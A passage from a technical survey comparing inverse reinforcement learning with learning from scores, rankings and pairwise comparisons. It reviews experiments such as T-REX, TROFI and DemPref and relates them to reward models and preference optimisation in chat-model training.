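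### Whether a fair test is possible

Burchfiel and colleagues think it is not. Their experiments on score-based IRL included no rival method, because they considered an "apples to apples" comparison with earlier work impossible. They list the differences in a table, which in slightly plainer words is:

| | Score-based IRL | Traditional IRL |
|---|---|---|
| What the expert does | Scores trajectories | Performs trajectories |
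| Who has to be near-optimal | The scorer | The demonstrator |
| Planning | Once, after finding the reward | To find the reward, then again to find the policy |
| Whose dynamics the method needs | The learner's | The learner's and the expert's |
| What the learned reward is | The expert's own | One that leads to the expert's behaviour |

Some of these entries fit Abbeel and Ng's algorithm better than they fit other methods. SCIRL, for example, finds its reward without repeated planning. The claim that scores lead to the expert's own reward depends on having enough scores, and Burchfiel and colleagues' learner had too few in tests with 63,000 features.

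A difference in dynamics between demonstrator and learner (the dynamics row) is a more serious obstacle to feature-expectation matching. If the demonstrator is a person on foot and the learner is a robot on wheels, the robot may have no policy that accumulates the same features. To work out what the person was trying to do, it also needs to know how she moves. Regression on scores avoids both problems because it uses only each trajectory's feature totals and score.

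Methods with different input requirements can still be compared, but the result depends on what the experimenter holds constant. If both learners get the same trajectories and one also gets scores, the experiment measures how much the scores improve learning. If both get the same number of hours of a person's time, it tests whether that time is better spent demonstrating or evaluating. If both get exactly the same evidence, it compares the algorithms, not the kinds of feedback.

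The 2006 paper that introduced IRLE doesn't help, because da Silva and colleagues ran no feature-matching method.

### The same trajectories, with and without scores

El Asri and colleagues kept the set-up of their other tests, with 50 random 100-state MDPs, but replaced the random trajectories with a fixed set from a simulated demonstrator. The demonstrator acted at random in a share β of the states and optimally in the rest, so it was a perfect expert at β = 0 and entirely random at β = 1.

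Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm, SCIRL, and score-based IRL received the same trajectories. Score-based IRL also received a noisy, rounded score for each trajectory from a program. The researchers found the best policy for each learned reward and measured how far that policy's value fell short of the optimum, with three runs in each MDP.

Scores helped when the demonstrator was poor. When the demonstrator was good, the two methods without scores did better. The table gives the approximate share of states in which the demonstrator had to act optimally for each method to equal score-based IRL:

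| Trajectories | Projection | SCIRL |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 60% | 40% |
| 500 | 80% | 55% |

The garden example shows why more data helps a robot that learns from scores more than one that matches features. Suppose the owner takes route A on some days and route B, which is worse, on others. A robot that matches her features will take B as often as she does, however many walks it records. A robot that learns from scores becomes less likely to choose B as the scores accumulate. If the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 1, this robot will choose B about 24% of the time with one score for each route, and about 1% of the time with ten. For the matching robot to do equally well, the owner would have to take A on 76% of days in the first case and about 99% in the second.

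This is the cleanest of the comparisons, since the scores are the only thing that one learner had and the others lacked. Getting the scores from a person would take a lot of time, though. Trajectories in the researchers' other tests averaged about 100 steps, and at that length someone scoring 300 of them would have to review about 30,000 steps. A person might also be less reliable than the program, whose errors were as likely to be too high as too low. Noisier scores would presumably lower the standard that the demonstrator has to meet.

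The test may also have put the projection algorithm at a disadvantage. El Asri and colleagues judged every method by the best policy for the reward it returned, which makes sense if the aim is to obtain a reward function. But Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers the mixture of policies that their search produces, not the best policy for the last reward in the search, and the mixture might have scored better.

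They advise checking how reliable the recorded behaviour is, and how much of it there is, before deciding whether to spend time scoring it. That seems right to the extent that anyone can check, but unlike the experimenters, people working from recordings usually don't know β.

### Ranked policies on a grid

Castro and colleagues compared RankIRL with Abbeel and Ng's algorithm in a room of 16 by 16 cells. Cells in even rows were clearly better than cells in odd rows, but the optimal policy did not show this difference. Both algorithms used one feature per cell and received the feature expectations of the optimal policy. RankIRL also received the feature expectations of three worse policies, ranked by quality. The best of the three travelled right along even rows only, the next travelled right along odd rows, and the worst travelled left along odd rows.

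RankIRL's learned reward favoured the even rows, and its policy consistently outperformed the one from Abbeel and Ng's algorithm by at least 20%. The advantage remained when the experimenters changed the number of sampled trajectories. They report similar results against maximum-margin planning, another method that learns from experts. They give no table or figure for these performance results, citing lack of space.

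A gap of 20% is surprising because the expert was optimal and the features left nothing out, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee implies that the search should end with a policy about as good as the expert's. The search may have stopped too early, or the experimenters may have scored the best policy for the final weights instead of the mixture. The second explanation seems more likely, because Castro and colleagues acknowledge the guarantee and then complain that the weights are unreliable and vary with the random policy that starts the search. If so, the result supports the view that feature matching is a poor way to learn a reward, which Abbeel and Ng would not dispute, but is weaker evidence of how well it learns to behave.

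The labels took almost no effort to produce, since they only ranked four policies and involved no human judgments. But the experimenters wrote the three worse policies themselves, and those policies differed in exactly the respect that the expert's behaviour did not reveal. Examples from ordinary bad drivers or clumsy robots might be less informative.

The result has also had little scrutiny. It comes from one small domain, in a paper that never passed peer review. Castro says in the preface that he would want to add the missing results and test more domains, and that he no longer has the code. The same paper's study of taxi drivers used real data but had no feature-matching baseline.

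### Rankings against adversarial imitation

The T-REX experiments are much larger. Brown and colleagues compared T-REX with two methods that learn from demonstrations. One was GAIL, an adversarial method developed from feature matching. The other was behavioural cloning from observation (BCO), which first takes 20,000 random steps to learn what each action does, then uses this to guess the demonstrator's actions and copies them.

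One set of tests used three simulated robots that had to move forward as far as possible. The demonstrations came from an agent at an early stage of training, and T-REX received their true ranking. GAIL received the same demonstrations plus the actions, which T-REX did not see. BCO received only the best demonstration. The table shows the average distance travelled. The "by date" column is for the version of T-REX that ranks demonstrations by date and needs no labels.

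| Robot and demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX | T-REX, by date | BCO | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, worst 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| HalfCheetah, worst 12 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 | 23.6 | 8.4 |
| HalfCheetah, worst 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 | 57.1 | 26.3 |
| Hopper, worst 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 | 3.5 | 8.1 |
| Hopper, worst 12 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 | 4.4 | 11.0 |
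| Hopper, worst 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 | 4.6 | 12.6 |
| Ant, worst 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Ant, worst 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 26.6 | 5.8 |

With the true ranking, T-REX beat both rivals in six of the eight cases. Ranking by date also won six. (The paper claims seven, but its own table puts GAIL ahead on the last set of Hopper demonstrations.)

Brown and colleagues write that BCO and GAIL usually fail to beat even the average demonstration because they imitate the demonstrator rather than infer what the demonstrator wanted. Yet GAIL beat the *best* demonstration on all three Hopper sets. With 40 demonstrations from Ant, T-REX travelled 7.3, while simple copying reached 26.6 and the best demonstration reached 54.6. T-REX's learned reward followed the true reward less closely for Ant than for the other robots, and a learner with a wrong reward can do worse than one that just copies.

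The conditions also differed slightly because T-REX's agent received the simulator's standard penalty for effort, a small part of the true reward. Brown and colleagues checked that this penalty alone did not make the robots walk.

In these tests, T-REX also tolerated wrong labels in about 15% of pairs. Brown and colleagues produced the errors by swapping neighbouring demonstrations in the smallest Hopper set, so the mislabelled pairs were mostly runs of similar quality. A judge who sometimes mistook a terrible run for a good one might do more harm at the same error rate.

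### Atari, with rankings from people

The other tests used eight Atari games. T-REX and BCO were given the same 12 recordings of each game from a partly trained agent. GAIL handled poor demonstrations so badly that Brown and colleagues gave it ten better ones from the policy that had produced the best of those 12, again with the actions included.

A repeat of the T-REX tests used rankings from Mechanical Turk workers, making this one of the few comparisons in which people did the judging. The scores below are for the best of three training runs, averaged over 30 games.

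| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, human ranking | Accuracy of human ranking | BCO | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% | 568 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% | 13 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0 | 59% | 8 | 0.3 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 | 78% | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% | −21 | −21 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% | 150 | 0 |
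| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% | 88 | 370 |

T-REX beat both competing methods in seven games with the true ranking and in six with the human one. Human labels were good enough for most games, including Beam Rider, where more than a third of them were wrong. In Enduro, where the labels were least accurate, the learned reward was useless. (The paper's main text gives 63% as the lowest accuracy, but its appendix lists 58.6% for Enduro.) In three games, human rankings led to clearly higher scores than true ones, presumably because of luck in training, so modest differences in score are weak evidence.

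The human rankings required 396 judgments per game, six for each of 66 pairs, and only 54 to 59 of the pairs produced a usable label. However, the people making the judgments did not need to be good at the games.

T-REX's very large margins over GAIL on Atari are weaker evidence for rankings than its closer results with robots. In Breakout, GAIL scored 0.3 when the average demonstration scored 14.5, so it failed at imitation itself rather than being limited by the quality of the demonstrations. Brown and colleagues cite earlier work by Tucker and others, who could not get methods of this family to work on Atari even with near-optimal demonstrations and extensive tuning. Li and colleagues later had similar trouble with a ranking method, and suspected that its reliance on adversarial IRL was to blame. The Atari results therefore mostly show that adversarial training failed to learn from screens.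 GAIL did learn something with the robots, and T-REX's lead there was smaller and less consistent.

Sugiyama's dialogue experiment also used human judges, and it has a similar problem. Maximum-entropy IRL, which could learn only from the highly rated conversations, did worse than the method that used the order of the ratings. Learning from bad examples as well is a real advantage of using evaluations, but it means that the result mixes the effect of the method with the effect of having more data. El Asri and colleagues, whose appointment system relied on real users' ratings, did not compare it with a method that learned from demonstrations.

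### Ranked recordings against expert examples

In a 2025 experiment, Sestini and colleagues compared rankings with expert demonstrations when the learner cannot practise. They gave TROFI 12 datasets of recorded robot behaviour and a ranking of some of the recordings by true return. The main methods they compared it with used examples of expert behaviour instead of a ranking. ORIL, like GAIL, trains a discriminator to recognise the expert and uses its output as a reward. DWBC uses a discriminator to decide which recorded actions to copy. OTR rewards recorded behaviour for resembling the expert's, and its figures come from its own paper, which did not include the three expert datasets. The comparison also included ordinary behavioural cloning, which copied all the recorded behaviour.

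Averaging the published scores separately for the three datasets of pure expert behaviour and the nine others gives a more mixed picture than the overall totals:

| Method | Extra information | Nine other datasets | Three expert datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| TROFI, best of four versions | Ranking | 78 | 106 |
| TROFI, any one version | Ranking | 72–75 | 104–106 |
| ORIL | Expert episodes | 73 | 48 |
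| OTR | Expert episodes | 73 | – |
| DWBC | Expert episodes | 42 | 102 |
| Behavioural cloning | None | 34 | 91 |

The four versions of TROFI differ in the share of recordings that are ranked. A user could not know in advance which version would do best on each dataset, so the second row is a fairer comparison than the first. In that row, TROFI is level with ORIL and OTR on the nine datasets that contain weaker behaviour, so a ranking seems to have been about as useful as a few expert episodes.

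TROFI's large overall lead over ORIL comes from the expert datasets. Sestini and colleagues explain that when nearly all the recordings are equally good, ORIL's discriminator has little to separate. But plain copying already works well on those datasets. TROFI's main strength was that it did reasonably well on nearly every dataset, while each rival with complete results did badly on at least one kind of data.

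Labeling would take fairly little work, since ranking 5% of the recordings was enough, but a person would make mistakes that a ranking by true return does not contain.

### Experiments that vary the algorithm

Other papers involve both traditions without comparing the two kinds of feedback. Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016), in *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, include a variant "based on inverse RL", which might sound like a baseline that learns from demonstrations. It is actually Ng and Russell's linear program with preferences put into it. Where the original program compares an expert's policy with other policies, theirs compares the preferred trajectory in each pair with the rejected one. It chooses weights between −1 and 1 to maximise

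Σₖ c( w·(ψₖ⁺ − ψₖ⁻) )

where ψₖ⁺ and ψₖ⁻ are the discounted feature totals of the preferred and rejected trajectories in pair k. The function c leaves positive numbers alone and doubles negative ones, so getting a pair wrong by some amount costs twice what getting it right by that amount earns.

Those tests compared the linear program only with other methods that learn from preferences, so they don't show whether a demonstrator would have been more useful. Two of the other methods were Bayesian versions of the same method. They took 80 to 150 seconds to estimate the weights on each task, while the linear program took less than a tenth of a second. The linear program performed well on all four tasks. On one, swinging up a two-link arm, it reached a median value of −211 after 15 rounds, against −385 for an older preference method. A program supplied the preferences, usually one per round. The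 results show that the mathematics of IRL also works with an evaluator's judgments, and can work with very few of them.

*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) comes closer to comparing the two approaches on the same evidence. Its method, LEOPARD, treats a demonstration as a judgment that the demonstrator's behaviour is better than anything the agent has done so far, and fits a reward to that judgment with a model similar to Plackett–Luce. In tests with demonstrations but no preferences, LEOPARD generally beat DeepIRL, a neural-network version of maximum-entropy IRL, and otherwise matched it.

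This suggests that the mathematical model of an evaluator's choices can be useful even without any evaluations. It replaces a choice among all possible trajectories, which maximum-entropy IRL has to approximate, with a choice among trajectories the learner has seen. The demonstrations came from an agent trained on the true reward. The experimenters also had the demonstrations' true ranking, which LEOPARD can use but DeepIRL cannot, so the two methods may not have had exactly the same evidence. Brown, Ek and Mullins ran every condition 16 times, compared with three runs for each of T-REX's Atari scores.

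*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) runs maximum-entropy IRL, adversarial IRL and a method based on preferences between trajectories in a single experiment. The paper studies how to measure the distance between reward functions, and it uses the three algorithms to produce the rewards it compares.

Labels can also come from recorded events instead of an evaluator. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) fits a linear reward to hospital records with the Bradley–Terry model. The preferred group contains expert trajectories and patients who remained stable, and the other group contains patients who went into shock or deteriorated towards it. Every record in one group is paired with every record in the other, so 100 records in each would give 10,000 comparisons. The method uses the failures to learn the reward but excludes them from a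 separate model that imitates behaviour, because they would make that model worse. The labels record what happened to the patients rather than how good their treatment was, and some patients deteriorate even under excellent care.

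## Using demonstrations and comparisons together

A learner can use demonstrations and comparisons at once. In the first garden, the owner's walks along route A put a lower limit on the penalty for a flowerbed, and her judgment that B is better than C puts an upper limit on it.

*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) describes comparisons as more accurate than demonstrations but less informative. Comparisons avoid two problems with demonstrations. Someone who steers a robot arm from a keyboard often can't make it do what she intends, and even skilled behaviour may not show what a person wants from a machine. The paper cites research by Basu and others, who found that people did not want their autonomous cars to drive as aggressively as they themselves drove.

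### A prior from demonstrations

Palan and colleagues' method, DemPref, treats the problem as one of updating beliefs. The learner starts with a probability distribution over the weights w, updates it with the demonstrations, and then updates it again after each comparison. By Bayes' rule,

P(w | all the evidence) ∝ P(w) × Π P(demonstration | w) × Π P(answer | w)

As an example of such an update in the garden, suppose the robot knows that a step costs 1 and thinks the cost of a flowerbed, b, is equally likely to be 1, 3 or 9. The owner walks along route A once. Under the maximum-entropy model, the probability of that walk is 0.27 if b = 1, 0.71 if b = 3 and 0.95 if b = 9. Multiplying each probability by the prior of ⅓ and rescaling gives the third column of the table. The owner then says B is better than C. The Bradley–Terry probabilities of that answer are 0.98, 0.88 and 0.02 for b = 1,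 3 and 9.

| Cost of a flowerbed | At the start | After the walk only | After the comparison only | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 13.8% | 52.2% | 29.0% |
| 3 (true) | 33.3% | 36.7% | 46.8% | 69.1% |
| 9 | 33.3% | 49.5% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

Based on the walk alone, the highest penalty is the most likely, because the more the owner minds flowerbeds, the more likely she is to choose A. The comparison alone slightly favours the lowest penalty, but the two together favour the true one.

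In its first update, DemPref takes the probability of the weights given the demonstrations to be proportional to exp(β w·Σf), where Σf is the sum of the demonstrations' feature totals and β sets how strongly they influence the learner. This is a shortcut, because it leaves out the denominator of the maximum-entropy model, Z(w), which also depends on w. The omission would matter a great deal in the garden, where Route A contains four steps and the shortcut would favour weights that *reward* steps. The denominator prevents this by accounting for the steps in the other routes. The shortcut does less harm when feature totals are centred near zero or when β is small. The journal version, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), uses a β of 0.02 in most of its experiments.

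### What a demonstration is worth

Palan and colleagues tested DemPref with simulated users on three tasks: driving on a highway, landing a spacecraft and reaching with a Fetch robot's arm. They measured how closely the learned weights matched the true ones in direction. The table shows how many questions the method needed to reach the same accuracy with and without a demonstration.

| Task | With one demonstration | With none |
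|---|---|---|
| Driving | 10 | 30 |
| Lunar lander | 10 | 35 |
| Reaching | 10 | 20 |

One demonstration therefore saved between 10 and 25 questions. Three demonstrations did better than one in the lander task and early in the driving task, but worse in the reaching task. Palan and colleagues explain that good demonstrations are harder to produce for the arm, so three poor ones lead the learner to assign high probability to the wrong weights. The missing denominator may have contributed, since each extra demonstration pushes the weights further towards the demonstrated features, regardless of the alternatives.

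The order of the evidence affects which questions the robot asks but not the final update, because multiplication gives the same result in any order. Bıyık and colleagues argue that demonstrations should come first, because a demonstration provides the same information whenever it arrives, and a robot that has already seen one can choose a better question. This is clearly right for a single question. For a series, their proof seems to need more than they show, because a robot that picks the best question at each step may not end up with the best series. They acknowledge that choosing questions this way has no theoretical guarantee, a weaker position than the 2019 paper on easy questions took. In simulations of four tasks, putting the demonstration first was consistently but only slightly better.

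A demonstration can also improve the questions. In an extension that Palan and colleagues call *iterated correction*, the person ranks two new trajectories together with her own demonstration, and her favourite replaces the demonstration in the next round. Each question then includes at least one reasonable option. The learner fits the rankings with the Plackett–Luce model. In separate tests, it learned as much from a ranking of three options as from a choice of the best of five. Iterated correction helped most when the demonstration was poor. With a poor demonstration in the driving task, the ordinary method needed far more than 25 questions to match iterated correction's result after 10.

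### Fifteen people and a robot arm

Palan and colleagues also compared DemPref with learning from demonstrations alone. Fifteen people taught a Fetch robot to reach a goal while keeping its hand low and avoiding a block. Each person gave five demonstrations to Bayesian IRL, which fits a distribution over rewards to demonstrations, and one demonstration and 15 answers to DemPref without iterated correction. The researchers chose these amounts because they made the two systems similarly accurate with a simulated user. They then trained a policy on each learned reward and showed participants the result in a slightly different layout.

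Participants judged that the DemPref robot did the task better and preferred it for future use (p = 0.02 for both). The IRL robot often didn't try to reach the goal. It had put too much weight on avoiding the block, and in one of the new layouts the block stood closer to the robot, so the penalty for approaching the block outweighed the reward for reaching the goal. This is the same kind of failure as the garden robot's overestimate of the penalty for flowerbeds, which did no harm until the robot moved.

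The results favour the combination over demonstrations given in a single layout with a robot arm that several participants said was hard to control. The experiment doesn't show how much the one demonstration added, because no group answered questions without giving one. Participants did not find DemPref significantly easier to use (p = 0.297). The robot took about 45 seconds to generate each question, and one person found it hard to tell what the questions were about. Bıyık and colleagues later made the questions easier, but they cite a finding by Habibian and others that easy questions can mislead a person into thinking the robot has learned less than it has.

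### Feedback as a choice from a set

DemPref needs one formula for demonstrations and another for comparisons. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a general recipe that covers both and many other kinds of feedback. It has two parts. The first is the set of options from which the person chose, even if nobody listed them. The second is a *grounding function*, ψ, which translates each option into robot behaviour, since a reward function can score behaviour but not a sentence or the press of a button. If the person chooses option c, the model is

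P(c | r) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over all the options c′, and β measures how reliably the person picks the best one. When an option corresponds to several possible behaviours, the formula uses their average reward. The table gives some of Jeon and colleagues' examples.

| Feedback | Options | Behaviour that each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories shown | The trajectory itself |
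| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have performed | The trajectory itself |
| Pushing the robot's arm | Every possible push | The robot's path, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Switching the robot off | Switching off or doing nothing | Staying still from then on, or carrying on |
| An instruction | Every instruction the person might have given | Any trajectory that fits the instruction, all equally likely |
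| Praise or punishment | +1 or −1 | What the robot did, or what the person expected it to do |

In this account, a demonstration and a comparison differ only in the options the person chooses from, as in Zhu and colleagues' treatment of maximum-entropy IRL. As β goes to infinity, the person never errs, and the formula reduces to a set of inequalities requiring the chosen option to have at least as much reward as every other. With two options, this is the constraint IRLE derives from a strict preference, except for ties.

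To combine different kinds of feedback, the learner multiplies their probabilities, using a separate β for each kind. It can also select the next kind of feedback by calculating the expected information gain of each. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations were best at first and comparisons were best later. This result supports DemPref's order without relying on the proof.

The recipe requires knowing which options the person considered, which is harder when nobody stated them. Suppose the owner takes route A without knowing that route B exists. She chose between A and C, and neither crosses a flowerbed, so her choice provides no evidence about b. A robot that assumes she considered all three routes will still raise the probability that b = 9 from 33% to 50%, as in the earlier table. Comparisons avoid this problem because the person sees both options.

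Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that, for any given reward function, each piece of feedback is independent of the rest. But Jeon and colleagues point out that a person who switches a robot off has also decided not to correct it or give it an instruction, and that decision is evidence about the reward. They call it a *meta-choice* and model it with the same formula, with the types of feedback as the options.

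### Ranking the expert above the learner

A learner can also combine the two kinds of evidence by turning demonstrations into comparisons. *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (2022) describes a game in which one player chooses the reward and the other chooses the policy. The basic version repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy and record which states it visits.
2. Add the ranking "the learner's behaviour is no better than the expert's".
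3. Train the reward to satisfy that ranking.
4. Improve the policy under the new reward.

The basic game closely resembles Abbeel and Ng's search, but it ranks only the latest policy, while theirs keeps every earlier policy as a constraint. The advantage of stating the problem in terms of rankings is that step 2 can include additional rankings, either taken from people's stored preferences or generated automatically by the algorithm.

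In the garden example, a stored judgment that B beats C would give the upper limit on b, which no ranking that ranks the owner first can provide.

The game is *general-sum*, so one player's gain need not equal the other's loss. The paper derives two algorithms from it, one in which the reward player leads and one in which the policy player leads. LEOPARD, which also turns demonstrations into rankings, uses a similar idea.

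### Learning what values mean and how much they matter

The methods so far use demonstrations and comparisons to estimate the same weights. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) uses them for separate steps in learning the values behind people's decisions, such as efficiency or sustainability in choosing a route. It first uses comparisons to learn a reward function for each value, which represents what that value means. It then uses demonstrations to estimate how much weight a particular person gives to each value.

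The method uses comparisons to learn what each value means, because behaviour that is best for a value doesn't reveal how that value ranks the worse options, as in Castro and colleagues' three-state example. It uses demonstrations to learn how much weight people give each value, because their ordinary behaviour is relatively easy to observe. It assumes that everyone in a society agrees on what the values mean and differs only in the weights.

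Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested their method in two simulations. In the first, a firefighter balances professionalism against proximity, which here means saving as many lives as possible, even at great risk. In the second, drivers cross part of the Shanghai road network, with 714 road segments, and weigh sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The learner received 10,000 comparisons for each value in the first simulation and 7,000 in the second. The complete learned reward ordered random pairs of trajectories correctly more than 99% of the time for the firefighters and at least 95% of the time for the drivers.

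The learned weights could be wrong even when accuracy was high. One simulated driver gave sustainability a weight of 0, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67, but the learned weights were 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Faster roads also save fuel in this network, so a preference for saving time looks much like a preference for saving fuel. The learned policy still chose virtually the same routes as the driver. But its weights misdescribe the driver's values, and predictions based on them could fail if faster roads no longer saved fuel, for example because of new vehicles.

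Both stages also had better data than a person would supply. Each comparison came with a number between 0 and 1, calculated from the true reward with the Bradley–Terry formula. The learner could recover the exact difference in reward from this number (0.73 means a difference of 1), so the comparisons were as informative as exact scores, up to a constant. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest approximating the numbers with people's ratings. For the second stage, they calculated how often each agent visited each state directly from its policy, so the result shows what an unlimited number of demonstrations could achieve.

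### Example answers and judged answers

Developers of chat models commonly use demonstrations first and then comparisons, as DemPref does. People write example answers to a set of prompts, and the developer trains the language model to predict them, which is called *supervised fine-tuning*. People then compare answers that the model has written, and the developer fits a reward model to their choices and trains the language model to score well on it. The example answers give the language model a better starting point for this training but, unlike the demonstrations in DemPref, don't directly affect the estimate of the reward.

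The terms of reinforcement learning translate as follows:

| Term | In a language model |
|---|---|
| State | The prompt and the answer so far |
| Action | The next token |
| Transition | Adding that token to the text |
| Trajectory | A complete answer |
| Return | Usually one score for the complete answer |
| Features | Numbers that a neural network computes from the text |

The last row is the loosest match. A designer chose the features in the driving simulator, such as "has just hit another car". A reward model typically ends with a weighted sum, w·φ, but training determines what φ measures.

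The link with feature matching comes from the last stage of training, which usually includes a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. Write π₀(y|x) for the probability that the fine-tuned model gives answer y to prompt x. The new policy π maximises the average of

r(x, y) − λ log( π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) )

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The solution is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/λ)/Z(x)

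This is the maximum-entropy formula with one change: π₀ makes some answers more likely than others before the reward has any effect. If the reward is w·φ(x, y), a developer can fit w to the example answers as Ziebart and colleagues fitted it to taxi routes. For an example answer y*, the gradient of log π(y*|x) is

(1/λ) × ( φ(x, y*) − the average of φ(x, y) over the model's answers )

Suppose one feature records whether an answer names a source. If 60% of people's answers name one and 20% of the model's do, the gradient is positive, so the weight on that feature rises. It stops rising when the two rates are equal. Learning a reward from example answers in this way is therefore feature-expectation matching.

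Supervised fine-tuning also makes the example answers more probable, but it adjusts the probability of each token directly. If the reward could be any function, fine-tuning and reward learning would have the same goal, because every policy π is optimal for the reward λ log(π/π₀). Learning a reward from the examples can therefore help only if it differs from fine-tuning in some other way. The reward may be simpler than the policy and generalise better to new prompts, which is how Abbeel and Ng explained their results on the grid. Or the learner may compare people's answers with its own, as in the ranking game.

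That second difference matters because fine-tuning trains the model to continue text that people wrote, but in use the model has to continue its own. If each token has a 1% chance of being a mistake that leads to text unlike the training data, about 63% of 100-token answers will contain at least one such mistake. Feature matching averages over the model's own answers, so training takes the effects of these mistakes into account if some feature measures them.

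The analogy fails in two places. First, the maximum-entropy formula for complete trajectories requires deterministic transitions. Adding a token is deterministic, but a user's reply or the result of a web search is not. In a long conversation, the formula would treat a helpful user as something the model had chosen, just as it treated the wind as the garden owner's choice. Second, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee requires the true reward to be a weighted sum of the features, and nobody can check this for features that a network has learned. If a true answer and a false one have the same φ, no w can give them different rewards, and matching people's feature averages exactly would not make the model truthful.

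The formula for π also allows one network to learn from both kinds of evidence. Solving it for the reward gives r(x, y) = λ log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + λ log Z(x). The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model takes the difference between two answers. Direct preference optimisation relies on this cancellation. A developer can add the log-probability of the example answers to the same objective:

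Σ log π(y*|x) + c Σ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here y⁺ is the preferred answer in each comparison and y⁻ is the rejected one. With c = 1, this is the logarithm of a product like the one Jeon and colleagues use, with one factor for each example and one for each comparison. In practice, c reflects how much the developer trusts the comparisons relative to the examples.

### What people can show and what they can judge

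As with the helicopter landings, judging an answer can be easier than producing one. Bıyık attributes poor robot demonstrations partly to the limits of human thinking, which also affect writing. Comparisons also cover the model's actual mistakes. Comparing an answer that has an invented reference with one that has a clumsy sentence shows which fault the evaluator considers worse. A collection of excellent answers provides little evidence about this because it contains few invented references.

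Demonstrations can show behaviour that the learner would not have found. Suppose a model answers a medical question ten times and never mentions a dangerous interaction between two drugs. An evaluator who picks the best of the ten cannot add the warning, but someone who writes a demonstration can include it. A written answer also provides a training signal at every token, whereas a comparison provides a single judgement of the whole text.

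Both arguments assume that people can recognise a good answer. Suppose one answer to a technical question is correct but hesitant, and another is confident but contains a subtle error. If evaluators notice the error one time in five and otherwise choose the confident answer, the correct answer wins 20% of the comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model then estimates its reward to be about 1.4 lower than the wrong answer's, since log(0.2/0.8) ≈ −1.4. Collecting more comparisons would not correct this.

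Adding demonstrations may not help, because people who overlook an error when they read may also make it when they write. A learner that multiplies the two kinds of evidence treats their errors as independent, so it counts a shared misunderstanding twice and becomes more confident in it. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand. Correcting a shared error takes evidence from outside the people's own judgment, such as a test that runs the code when the answer is a computer program. Many other kinds of answer have no such test.
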